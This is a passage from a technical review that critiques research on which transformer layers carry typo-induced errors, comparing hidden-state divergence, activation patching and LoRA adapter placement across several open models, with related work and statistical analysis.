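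The team excluded two other models. Adapters had little effect on Gemma-2-9B at any depth. The changes in the published table were at most half a point, and most came from a single seed per window. Mistral-7B lost between 4.3 and 19.4 points depending on the window. The team attributed this loss to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because one adapter retrained at $10^{-5}$ instead of $5\times10^{-5}$ gained 0.13 points.

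### Cascade disruption

Labiosa and colleagues propose that the losses come from what they call cascade disruption. An adapter at an early layer changes the hidden states that every later layer receives, even for clean text that the model already handled well. The later layers were trained on the original states, so a correction meant for typos can break computations that worked before.

To test this, they ran 200 clean inputs through each model with and without its adapter and computed LRD between the two runs. The hidden states were identical before the adapted window, then differed from the window through every later layer. The total difference was largest for the earliest windows.

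Much of this follows from the architecture. An adapter can't affect earlier layers, and any adapter that has an effect will change later ones. If the total sums the differences at all later layers, it also favors early windows, because an adapter at layers 0 to 4 can disturb all 32 layers of Llama-3, while one at layers 27 to 31 can disturb only five.

The stronger test is whether more disruption means more harm. Across six windows per model, the rank correlation between total disruption on clean text and the change in noisy accuracy was −0.66 in Phi-3.5, −0.54 in Qwen, −0.60 in Llama-3 and −0.43 in Mistral. All four are negative, but none is statistically significant, since with six windows a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size. Layers 0 to 4 caused the most disruption but less harm than the middle windows, so the amount of disruption can't fully explain the harm.

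The correlations come from a second set of adapters, trained because the original ones were no longer available. This retraining also repeated the sweep. Phi-3.5 lost 5.9 points at layers 10 to 14, and Qwen lost 7.6 at layers 8 to 11. Llama-3 lost 12.2 points at layers 10 to 14, a window the first sweep did not include. Its worst known window is therefore also deeper than the layers where patching helps. Qwen's gain of 0.3 in the deepest window became a loss of 0.3, as expected if the true effect is zero.

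The team then varied the width of the adapter window in Phi-3.5. Around layer 12, adapting three, five and seven layers lowered the score by 2.8, 5.3 and 7.8 points, roughly one point per layer. In the deepest layers, the changes were 0.0, +0.2 and −0.6 points. These adapters therefore work badly in the middle of the network at all three widths, at least in this model.

The harm nearly disappeared on MMLU. Adapting layers 10 to 14 lowered Phi-3.5's accuracy by 1.8 points, and adapting any other window in Phi-3.5 or Qwen changed accuracy by less than half a point. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that damage builds up as a model writes a long solution, as errors may after a layer is removed. This is plausible, but it would apply equally to any damage from training, whether or not a cascade caused it.

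### Two failed predictors

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to find good sites from the frozen model alone. One measure was the effective rank of the query and value weights, computed like the effective rank of a product of Jacobians but with $\sigma_i$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$. The other was the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the same weights,

$$\tfrac12\left(\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_Q}\right\rVert_F + \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial W_V}\right\rVert_F\right),$$

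which measures how strongly a small change to them would affect the loss.

In the first three models, both measures correlated with how well adapters worked at each layer, with coefficients of 0.54 to 0.75 in absolute value. But the signs in Phi-3.5 were the opposite of those in Llama-3 and Mistral. Before running the sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, the team recorded a prediction that layers 8 to 11 would be the best site, but they were the worst. For Gemma, the measures pointed to layers 24 to 29, but no site there was clearly better than another.

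Labiosa and colleagues fitted these two measures to adapter scores that an evaluation error had distorted. The test is evidence against the measures as fitted, but not against gradients in general.

### The 100-token limit

In the earlier experiments, the evaluation program stopped each model after 100 new tokens. It then searched the output for the line that gives the final number at the end of a GSM8K solution. When a solution ran past the limit, the program found no number and scored the answer as empty, even if the reasoning up to that point was correct.

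The scoring counted correct solutions as wrong if they were too long, which favoured any adapter that made solutions shorter. For example, if a model solves 80% of the problems but 30% of its correct solutions are too long, its measured accuracy is 56%. If an adapter lowers true accuracy by 4 points to 76% but leaves only 10% of the correct solutions too long, measured accuracy rises by 12.4 points to 68.4%.

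Something similar happened to a Phi-3.5 adapter at layers 15 to 19. The team had trained it with an additional stability loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stab}} = 1 - \cos\big(\bar h_{\text{adapted}},\ \bar h_{\text{frozen}}\big),$$

which penalizes the adapter for moving the averaged hidden states away from those of the frozen model. With the 100-token limit, it appeared to improve noisy accuracy by 7.3 points. When the team rescored the same adapter with a limit of 512 tokens, the gain became a loss of 3.5. A Qwen adapter at layers 24 to 27, trained without the stability loss, went from +11.6 to −7.5.

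The team also retrained the Phi-3.5 adapter with and without the stability loss and scored both versions with the longer limit. The stability loss lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points, depending on the seed. They now recommend comparing any such method with a control whose outputs have the same length. The problem does not affect MMLU because its answers are single letters.

The correction also revealed a large effect of training. The rescored Qwen adapter lost 7.5 points, while newly trained adapters at the same layers gained 0.3. This difference of 7.8 points is almost as large as the 8.1 points between Qwen's best and worst windows.

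### Placement, recipe or an impossible task?

Under a single training recipe, adapters in the deep windows did much better than those in the middle ones, so placement clearly matters. But the recipe may have caused the harm, and the middle layers may only be the most vulnerable to it. The clearest evidence for this comes from Mistral, where a lower learning rate removed the loss in the only window tested. Mistral's losses follow much the same pattern across depth as those of the other models. Labiosa and colleagues did not report repeating the other models' sweeps at the lower rate, so those models' losses could be milder cases of the same problem.

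The results on clean problems support the same conclusion. When all layers were adapted, accuracy fell by about as much on clean text as on noisy text, so the models mostly became worse at maths, regardless of spelling.

The training targets could have caused this. An untrained adapter changes nothing, so every window started at a score of zero. A large drop from there means that training to reproduce the target solutions did not produce more correct answers. GSM8K's reference solutions are terse, and a model that copies their style may skip some of the intermediate steps it would normally write. The apparent gains under the 100-token limit fit this explanation, because they depended on shorter output.

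Other experiments show that the choice of training solutions can matter even when all of them are correct. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Ren, Chen and Liu, 2025) also adapted only the query and value matrices, at rank 8. An earlier version of Mistral-7B reached 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step solutions and 59.2% after training on solutions that Claude wrote without special instructions. In *Can I understand what I create?* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 76.7% on GSM8K after LoRA training on material it had generated.

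The typos in the training problems are a less likely cause. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that typographical noise in training data occasionally improved performance slightly, while wrong labels reduced it the most.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy without typos. They trained adapters throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on clean, general instructions, and its GSM8K score fell from 85.3% to 77.9%. With a single adapter on an MLP matrix in layer 1, the score was 84.9%. When they trained on maths problems instead, an adapter on the value matrix of layer 0, 1 or 9 gave scores of 86.4%, 86.5% and 85.6% respectively. Early adapters are therefore not harmful in themselves, at least on clean text and at the lower learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.

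They chose the MLP matrix by estimating how strong a training signal each possible adapter would receive at the start. Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero and the gradient for $B$ is $\frac{\alpha}{r}GA^{\top}$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix. Averaged over random choices of $A$, the expected squared length of the gradient for $B$ is

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2\frac{r}{3\,d_{\text{in}}}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G\rVert_F^2,$$

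where $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the matrix. The signal peaked at an MLP matrix in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 6 of Qwen3-8B. In Llama, the average score over seven tests fell from 63.0 to 55.8 as the team moved the adapter to sites with weaker signals. Those sites were also all in attention matrices, and two of the four were in later layers (9 and 11), so the signal may not be the only reason.

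Labiosa and colleagues stress that a patch supplies the exact clean state, while an adapter has to compute a correction from the damaged state, using the same weights for every problem, and also acts on words that need no correction. This difference can explain why an adapter gains little where a patch works well. It explains large losses less convincingly, since leaving the adapter at zero would have avoided them.

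A crossed experiment would separate the effect of placement from that of the training recipe. It would train adapters in every window at two learning rates and two training lengths, on both the reference solutions and the model's own correct solutions, with and without typos in the problems. Placement would be the cause if the middle windows still did the most harm under every recipe, and the recipe would be the cause if the losses disappeared with a lower learning rate or the model's own solutions. The adapters trained on clean problems would serve as a control. If they caused losses just as large, the harm would not come from correcting typos.

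To test the limits of a learned correction, one could instead fit a rank-4 map that predicts clean hidden states from perturbed ones, without training it to imitate solutions. On new problems, its predictions would be used in place of the exact clean states. If the exact states restored the answers but the predicted states did not, the difficulty would lie in learning a correction that works for all inputs.

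### When early adapters work

Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, provide a counterexample to the advice to place adapters as deep as possible. They gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of the last variable. Qwen3-8B managed only 15.5% on programs with two chains of 24 lines each. The team then placed one rank-8 adapter directly on the residual stream at the input of layer 14 of 36,

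$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BAh,$$

where $s$ is a trained scaling factor that stayed close to 1. With 65,537 trained parameters, accuracy rose to 99%.

Placing the adapter later made it less effective, the opposite of the result in the typo sweep. In a separate comparison, the adapter reached 96.5% at layer 14 but only 54.5% at layer 26, little better than choosing between the two chains at random. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest chain that the model could follow reliably from 20.5 lines to 5.2. The adapter enabled the frozen middle layers to pass information further along the chain, so it needed enough of those layers after it.

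To limit side effects, Jin and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity on that text rose only from 10.14 to 10.148. This shows that an early adapter need not disrupt the model much on ordinary text, although there may be side effects that perplexity doesn't capture. The stability loss in the typo experiments was also meant to limit change, but it applied to averaged hidden states instead of predictions.

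Jin and colleagues used patching on the frozen models to find the layer after which restoring a variable's clean state at its own position recovered less than half of its effect. This cutoff predicted where adapters would stop working to within one layer of the observed range in three of four new models, but missed by five layers in the fourth. Placing the cutoff at 48% of the model's depth did about as well across all nine models tested, although the team chose that rule after seeing the results.

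Early adapters also outperformed later ones on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The earliest ones tested improved Qwen3-8B by 11.4 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 17.9. In Qwen, an adapter at layer 6 scored 13 points higher than one at layer 30. These models gave short answers without written reasoning, so damage had little chance to build up. Learning to combine facts is also a different task from correcting typos, so the result does not show that early adapters would work for typos.

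No single rule covers all these cases. *PLoP* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2025) describes earlier findings on whether to adapt attention or MLP matrices as inconclusive. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) placed adapters at the layers that change most during ordinary fine-tuning, but spreading the same number of parameters over all layers usually worked better. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports the finding closest to the typo sweep. In hybrid models, which combine attention with another kind of processing, the component that mattered most when the models ran was the least suitable for LoRA.

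### Locating a fact and editing it

The mismatch between patching and repair has a precedent. After Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to justify editing facts in the middle MLP layers, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing really identifies the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one at different layers. They measured success as

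$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9.

Edits generally did not work better where the tracing effect was stronger, though they should if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

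These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. The result still shows that an edit can succeed far from where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that a change at one layer can override what the others contribute.

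They also tried several other editing tasks. In one, called Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject of the sentence and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. This task is the closest to repairing typos, and tracing helped most there, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer did. They concluded that tracing shows where hidden states carry a fact, which is a different question from where to change the weights.

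*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that how closely tracing effects match editing success depends on the model. It examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits kept working beyond the layers with the largest tracing effects. These correlations compare averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing could identify a layer that works well on average without helping to choose a layer for each fact.

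### Early layers and corrupted images

The best evidence for repairing input noise near the input comes from work on images. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, accuracy was 52.6% without retraining, 79.9% after retraining the whole network and 82.8% after retraining only the first block, which was the best one to retrain. Middle blocks worked best when the classes contained new kinds of objects, and the last layer worked best when the relation between images and labels changed.

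A small calculation shows why the first layer can be enough. Take a two-layer network $f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, and suppose a corruption turns every image $x$ into $Mx$ for some invertible matrix $M$. Replacing $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ gives

$$BM^{-1}(Mx) = Bx,$$

so the rest of the network receives exactly what it received before. If a camera doubles the brightness of every pixel, halving the first layer's weights undoes it. Changing only the last layer may not help, because the first layer may already have discarded the necessary information.

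Typos lack this regularity. Each typo breaks a different word into different fragments, so no single matrix turns both "twcie" and "mornign" back into the intended words. Wrong capitals might be a fairer comparison, since the same kind of change affects every word, but the adapter sweep gives only averages over all six types of noise.

The training methods differ too. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for each setting and stopped training when accuracy on held-out images stopped improving. These precautions would probably have prevented at least some of the losses in the adapter sweep. Their tests used only corrupted images, so they do not show whether the retrained networks still handled clean ones.

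Gradients were a better guide in these experiments. One method set the learning rate for each group of weights in proportion to the norm of its gradient divided by the norm of its weights. It reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which was better than retraining all weights at the same rate but worse than retraining the best block found by trial.

Some language-model results fit the same idea that a change should be made near the part of the network it concerns. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), retraining only the last layer of Bloom-7.1B, or the last two of Qwen-3-32B, worked best for keeping answers in the requested language. *AuRA* (2026) teaches a language model to accept raw audio by placing LoRA in its first layers, although this placement was a design choice rather than the result of comparing depths.

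### Measuring what a repair leaves behind

Zhan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Repairability*, measure repair directly instead of inferring it from the size of the damage. They work with image networks that have lost 90% or more of their weights to pruning. Their repair rescales each channel's activations towards their original variance and updates the statistics used for normalization, without any gradient training.

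For each layer, they prune only that layer and measure how far its activations move from their original values, before and after the repair. Ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, relative repairability is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{after repair}}}{D_{\text{before repair}}}.$$

If pruning causes a distortion of 0.4 in one layer and the repair reduces it to 0.1, then $R$ is 0.25. If the distortion in another layer falls only from 0.2 to 0.18, then $R$ is 0.9. Pruning distorted the first layer twice as much, but the damage there is easier to repair. An $R$ above 1 means that the repair increased the distortion.

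The team removed more weights from layers with low $R$ and fewer from those with high $R$. After losing 95% of its weights, a ResNet18 recovered to 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.9% when the team used only the size of the distortion to decide where to prune. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the figures were 11.9% and 10.0%. The advantage depended on how much they pruned. On CIFAR-100 at 90%, a simple rule based on layer shapes did slightly better (38.5% against 37.6%), and at 97.5% all methods had accuracy close to chance.

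The measure depends on the repair method as well as the layer, so a different method could reverse the ranking. It is also based on activations, and as with LRD, less distortion does not guarantee more correct answers. A version for typos would use several training recipes. For each, it would compare a layer's divergence from the clean run with and without an adapter, and report the change in accuracy.

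## Do the three measures disagree?

Labiosa and colleagues conclude that sensitivity, causal influence and repair give three different maps of the same network. Their argument has four premises:

1. LRD, patching recovery and adapter benefit are all reasonable ways to score how responsible a layer is for a failure.
2. The scores are reliable in models that pass the 80% patching gate.
3. In those models the scores peak at different layers, and LRD and patching rank the layers in nearly opposite orders.
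4. Random error can't explain this, because noisy measurements of a single property would still tend to agree.

To compare the rankings, they computed Spearman's correlation across the layers of each model. The brackets hold 95% intervals, or p-values for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Passes the gate | LRD and patching | LRD and adapter benefit | Patching and adapter benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Yes | −0.88 (−0.99 to −0.79) | −0.55 (−0.88 to +0.62) | +0.48 (−0.84 to +0.91) |
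| Llama-3-8B | Yes | −0.72 (−0.98 to −0.45) | +0.63 (−0.02 to +0.91) | −0.64 (−0.76 to +0.09) |
| Mistral-7B | No | −0.75 (−0.97 to −0.55) | +0.69 (+0.13 to +0.85) | −0.73 (−0.82 to −0.08) |
| Gemma-2-9B | No | +0.39 (−0.43 to +0.83) | +0.09 (−0.38 to +0.69) | +0.74 (+0.26 to +0.92) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | +0.03 (p = 0.87) | +0.41 (p = 0.80) | −0.17 (p = 0.60) |

In the two models that pass the gate, only the correlation between LRD and patching is clearly different from zero. Patching and adapter benefit correlate positively in Phi-3.5 and negatively in Llama-3, but neither correlation is significant. These correlations therefore provide little evidence about whether repair gives a third map.

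Labiosa and colleagues label all three models that fail the gate exploratory, yet they cite Mistral's −0.75 as support and set aside Gemma's +0.39 as a product of unreliable patching. If failing the gate disqualifies Gemma, it also disqualifies Mistral, which leaves only two models as evidence for opposite rankings. Qwen2.5-14B also passed the gate, but the team left it out because they had preregistered a two-model comparison. Its correlation would probably be negative, since its divergence grows with depth and patching works worst in its late layers.

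### A contradiction in Phi-3.5

Phi-3.5 has the strongest correlation, at −0.88, but its negative sign is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The model's divergence is reportedly large in the early layers and smaller later on, and patching works best at layers 1 to 8. If both scores are high in the early layers, their correlation should be positive.

Small irregularities in the curves can't account for this. If all eight of those layers had above-median divergence, the lowest possible correlation across 32 layers would be −0.44. A correlation of −0.88 requires at least five of the eight to have below-median divergence.

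The other correlations help to narrow down the problem. According to the paper's descriptions, LRD and patching recovery fall with depth in Phi-3.5, while adapter benefit mostly rises. In Llama-3, patching recovery falls and the other two mostly rise. These trends imply the following signs:

| | LRD and patching | LRD and adapter benefit | Patching and adapter benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5, expected | + | − | − |
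| Phi-3.5, reported | − | − | + |
| Llama-3, expected | − | + | − |
| Llama-3, reported | − | + | − |

The three measures agree for Llama-3. For Phi-3.5, both mismatches involve patching, and turning the patching curve upside down would remove them. One possible explanation is that the calculation flipped the curve.

Another possibility is that Phi-3.5's spike occurs only at the embeddings. If divergence dropped immediately after layer 0 and then rose slowly, it would still be lower at the end than at the start, and layers 1 to 8 would have low LRD. But then the early layers would not have the large divergence that the paper describes, and this would not explain the adapter correlations.

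The adapter scores behind these correlations may also be out of date. Labiosa and colleagues say they used the corrected evaluation throughout, but also that they fitted their weight and gradient predictors for Phi-3.5, Llama-3 and Mistral to scores from the faulty one. They don't discuss the conflict over the −0.88 correlation. A table of Phi-3.5's LRD and patching recovery for every layer would probably resolve it. Until someone publishes one, I would not count this correlation as evidence for anything, which leaves only the correlation for Llama-3.

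### How many layers count as evidence?

Neighbouring layers have similar scores because each layer changes the residual stream only modestly. Labiosa and colleagues estimate that the 32 layers of Llama-3 are equivalent to only 3 to 5 independent measurements. They therefore used a moving-block bootstrap, which rebuilds the curves 10,000 times from randomly chosen runs of five neighbouring layers and recomputes the correlation each time. By this test, the correlation between LRD and patching had p < 0.001 in Phi-3.5, Llama-3 and Mistral.

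An exact rank test could not give such a small p-value with so few independent layers. Five layers can be ranked in 5! = 120 orders, all equally likely if the two rankings are unrelated. One order matches a given ranking exactly and one reverses it, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017. Even a correlation of −0.9 has a p-value of 10/120, or about 0.083. With three layers the minimum is about 0.33, and at least seven layers are needed to get below 0.001.

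The bootstrap gives smaller values because it tests whether the trends are consistent within the model, not how often two unrelated smooth curves would correlate this strongly. If one curve rises and the other falls across the whole network, almost every resample contains the same two trends, and the correlation hardly ever reaches zero. The team also tried block sizes from 2 to 8 and found p < 0.05 every time, but changing the block size doesn't remove the trends.

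The team measured all 32 layers of Llama-3, though, so if the curves are accurate, we don't need a p-value to say that LRD and patching rank those layers in nearly opposite orders. The small effective sample matters when we generalize about how sensitivity and causal influence are related.

### Opposite trends with depth

The number of layers before a given point in a network and the number after it have a rank correlation of exactly −1, so a score that grows with the first will be negatively correlated with a score that grows with the second, whatever the individual layers do. In late-accumulation models, LRD grows as the disturbance passes through more layers. Patching may work better when more layers remain, because a patch that misses some positions or leaves keys and values perturbed does worse the later it is applied.

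A partial correlation removes the shared dependence on depth. If $\rho_{SP}$ is the correlation between sensitivity and patching, and $\rho_{SD}$ and $\rho_{PD}$ are their correlations with depth, it is

$$\rho_{SP\cdot D} = \frac{\rho_{SP} - \rho_{SD}\,\rho_{PD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{SD}^2)(1-\rho_{PD}^2)}}.$$

Labiosa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between LRD and patching in Llama-3. Two ordinary trends with depth are enough to produce this result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that LRD has a correlation of 0.9 with depth and patching has one of −0.8. The product of these correlations is −0.72, so the partial correlation between LRD and patching, controlling for depth, is zero.

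Labiosa and colleagues are right to reject random error as an explanation, because it pulls a correlation towards zero and can't turn a true positive correlation into a strongly negative one. But their argument doesn't rule out an error that grows with depth, which can reverse the sign. Suppose that complete patches at four successive layers would rescue 50, 55, 60 and 65% of failures, while LRD rises over the same layers. The true correlation is +1. If a flaw in the patching lowers these rates by 0, 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, the measured rates are 50, 45, 40 and 35%, and the correlation becomes −1.

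### Where the measures point

The three measures partly disagree in both Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, but neither model clearly has three different peaks. In Llama-3, LRD and adapter benefit are both highest in the deep layers, while patching has more effect in the early ones. In Phi-3.5, the descriptions of the curves suggest that LRD and the effect of patching are both higher in early layers, while adapter benefit is higher in deep ones.

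The Llama-3 result counts against the advice not to place adapters where LRD or patching points. In that model, high LRD points towards the best window in the sweep, so a rule to avoid high-LRD layers would have led an engineer away from it.

The sweep only weakly supports the claim that flagged layers are the worst places for adapters. The three usable models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points with adapters at layers 0 to 4, and the largest losses came from adapters somewhat deeper. If every layer where patching beats the baseline counted as flagged, the flagged layers in Phi-3.5 would include the worst window, layers 10 to 14, but mostly deep windows would be left for comparison. The result would then show only that deep adapters do less harm.

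Labiosa and colleagues had registered a prediction that windows away from the flagged early layers would do less damage. They count Qwen and Llama-3 as successes and Phi-3.5 as a failure, because none of Phi-3.5's windows clearly improved accuracy. Counting Qwen as a success is generous, because the comparison is between the deepest window and layers 8 to 11, which were picked out using weight and gradient statistics rather than patching.

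### Six strands of evidence

Labiosa and colleagues acknowledge that no single experiment decides the matter. They rest their case on six strands, each meant to exclude a different way of explaining the disagreement away:

| Finding | Measures involved | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| LRD and patching rank layers in opposite orders | LRD, patching | Evidence against agreement blurred by random error |
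| LRD and adapter benefit correlate negatively in Phi-3.5, positively in Llama-3 and Mistral | LRD, adapters | A possible link between a model's profile and its best adapter sites |
| LRD profiles have similar shapes on three tasks | LRD | Evidence that the profiles are not specific to maths |
| Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 also differ on new kinds of noise | LRD | Evidence that the profiles are not specific to the original noise |
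| Adapters do badly at flagged sites | Patching, weight and gradient statistics, adapters | A test that does not use correlations between layers |
| Late accumulation strengthens with size within a model family | LRD | Evidence that the profiles are not just labels for families |

Three of the six concern only LRD. They make LRD more credible as a measure, but its profile could be stable whether or not the patching curves agree with it.

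The correlation between LRD and adapter benefit changes sign across models, but this is less informative than it seems. If deep adapters do best in every model, the sign depends only on whether LRD rises or falls with depth, which the profiles already show. Only Mistral's correlation is significant, and its adapters were trained at the learning rate that the team later blamed for the adapters' losses.

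The adapter sweep provides the most useful evidence. In Llama-3, patching in a clean state works best at layer 1, but training an adapter on layers 0 to 4 lowers accuracy. Restoring a state therefore has a different effect from learning to correct it, although a better training recipe might reduce the difference.

The team acknowledges most of these weaknesses, including the small effective sample and the reliance on two models, and claims only the signs of the adapter correlations, not their sizes. They are less careful when they say that the opposition between LRD and patching rules out noisy agreement "alone", which assumes random errors.

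### Not interchangeable, or opposed?

The measures could disagree weakly, meaning that a layer's score on one is an unreliable guide to its score on another, or strongly, meaning that a high score on one predicts a low score on another. A correlation of zero would be evidence for weak disagreement and against strong disagreement.

Work on editing facts supports the weak claim. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained, across several editing tasks and four methods. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for models that get stuck repeating themselves. In one model, deletion indicated that the repeated token enters the residual stream most strongly at layers 13 to 15, but the best edit was at layers 10 and 12.

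Other studies distinguish what a layer represents from how it affects the output. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that patching the direction that encodes a number's size affected comparisons at layer 5 but not in late layers, although the late layers represented size in an orderly way. The late layers may still use size in a form that a patch along one direction misses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped final-layer states that looked similar in two contexts and found that the predictions followed the swapped state. Any complete swap at the last layer would have this effect, but the result shows that states that are close together can produce different predictions.

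*reward-lens* offers the closest parallel to the strong claim. It compared each component's direct contribution to a reward model's score with the effect of patching that component. Across 64 components, none of the six rank correlations was above 0.3, and three were negative, including the only two significant ones. Late MLPs had the largest direct contributions, while early components had the largest patching effects. But each correlation used a single pair of texts, and direct contribution differs from sensitivity to a perturbation.

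Several results instead show larger effects from the layers that change most. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 17 models with system prompts, the instructions that precede a user's message. For each model, it identified the five layers that the prompt changed most and the five it changed least, then replaced their states with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the states of the most-changed layers had the larger effect on how much of the output looked like code. The test's design partly favors this result, since replacing a state with a nearly identical one can't do much. The test also used only ten coding questions per model. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that the layers that change most matter least.

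*RSRA* (2026) also found that sensitivity and influence were aligned. Removing the parts of a trained adapter that moved hidden states most did the most damage at every removal rate from 5 to 25%.

Measures of influence and repair sometimes agree too. Han and colleagues corrected 11.3% of Llama-3's failures by fine-tuning layers 3 to 5, compared with 7.2% in Qwen and 4.9% in Mistral, where patching had mostly failed. These figures don't count correct answers that the fine-tuning broke, but the adapter sweep does. Zhang and colleagues placed a single adapter at the shallow site with the strongest gradient signal in Llama-3.1-8B and got an average score of 61.8, compared with 58.2 with adapters throughout the model. However, they were doing ordinary instruction tuning, not repairing typos.

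Whether the measures agree can also depend on the model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) confined weight edits to the layers with the strongest causal effects in models that act as agents. This beat the default edit in Qwen with all three random seeds but failed in Gemma, Nemo and OLMo-3. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tracing matched editing success closely in LLaDA but only loosely in Dream. Tracing agreed with two other measures of causal influence in both models, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so the mismatch in Dream came from the difference between influence and editing, not from an unreliable tracing method.

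Results from several methods and tasks therefore support the weak claim. The strong claim may hold for typos in some models, but it conflicts with too many of these results to be a general rule.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would start with questions that have one-token answers and typos that leave the token count unchanged. Garg and Beck already select examples for patching this way. They tokenize both versions, mark the positions where the tokens differ and discard pairs of unequal length. They then patch the changed and unchanged positions separately. This split matters because patching every position at once gives the same result at every layer. Patching only the changed positions at a given layer shows how much of the typo's effect can still be undone there, and patching the others shows how much has spread to them.

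All three measures should use the same misspelled words. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupting different tokens makes patching trace different information. In the baker problem, a typo in "twice" affects the calculation, while one in "baker" probably doesn't.

All three measures should also use the same problems and the same noise. Labiosa and colleagues computed LRD on 200 or 500 problems and patching on 50 to 100, and they averaged their adapter scores over six kinds of noise. Researchers could then split the shared problems in half and compute each map on both halves. If the two LRD maps correlated at 0.9 and the two patching maps at 0.6, LRD and patching should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$ if they measure the same property. A much lower correlation would mean that the two measures really disagree.

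To control for depth, the analysis could compare problems within each layer, extending the approach that Hase and colleagues took to editing:

$$r_{il} = a_l + b_i + \beta\,s_{il} + \varepsilon_{il}.$$

Here $s_{il}$ is the divergence of problem $i$ at layer $l$, and $r_{il}$ is the margin that a patch restores. The terms $a_l$ and $b_i$ absorb what is typical of the layer, including its depth, and of the problem, and $\varepsilon_{il}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta$ shows whether an unusually large divergence at a layer goes with an unusually effective patch there. Each problem's gain from an adapter can replace $r_{il}$ in the equation, provided the adapters come from several training recipes. The evidence would come from thousands of problems instead of 3 to 5 effective layers.

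Each model would contribute one estimate of $\beta$, but models from the same family should not count as independent. If the sign of $\beta$ were random, the probability that eight unrelated families would all share the same sign would be 2/256, or 0.8%. If the strong claim is true, $\beta$ should be negative in nearly all of them. If $\beta$ were near zero or mixed in sign, and the layer maps agreed less than their reliability allows, the results would support only the weak claim. If the maps agreed about as well as their reliability allows, the disagreement that Labiosa and colleagues found would probably come from how they measured it.

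## How the patterns change with model size

Evidence on sensitivity suggests that the divergence caused by typos shifts towards the late layers as models grow. There is much less evidence on how causal influence and repair change with model size.

### The late-to-early ratio

To compare models with different numbers of layers, Labiosa and colleagues divide the average LRD in the deepest third of a model by the average in the shallowest third:

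$$\text{late-to-early ratio} = \frac{\text{mean LRD, deepest third}}{\text{mean LRD, shallowest third}}.$$

A ratio of 4 means that the clean and perturbed runs are four times as far apart in the deepest third as in the shallowest. The team computed it on GSM8K for three Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models, using the six types of noise from their main analysis:

| Model | Layers | Lowest and highest of the six types | Average |
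|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.34–1.92 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 2.24–3.49 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 3.17–4.93 | 4.10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 1.28–2.51 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 3.25–7.0 | 5.29 |

The ratio rises with size for every type of noise in both families. Resampling the 200 problems used for Llama-3-8B changes its ratio by only about 0.2, so sampling error is not a serious worry. The models within each family share a tokenizer, so a given typo splits a word into the same tokens at every size.

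But five models is a small sample. If size had no effect, the three Qwen models would still line up in order of size one time in six and the two Llama models one time in two, so both would happen together about 8% of the time. The agreement among the six types of noise adds little evidence, because all were tested on the same models. Both families show late accumulation, so the scans don't show how spike-and-suppress models change with size.

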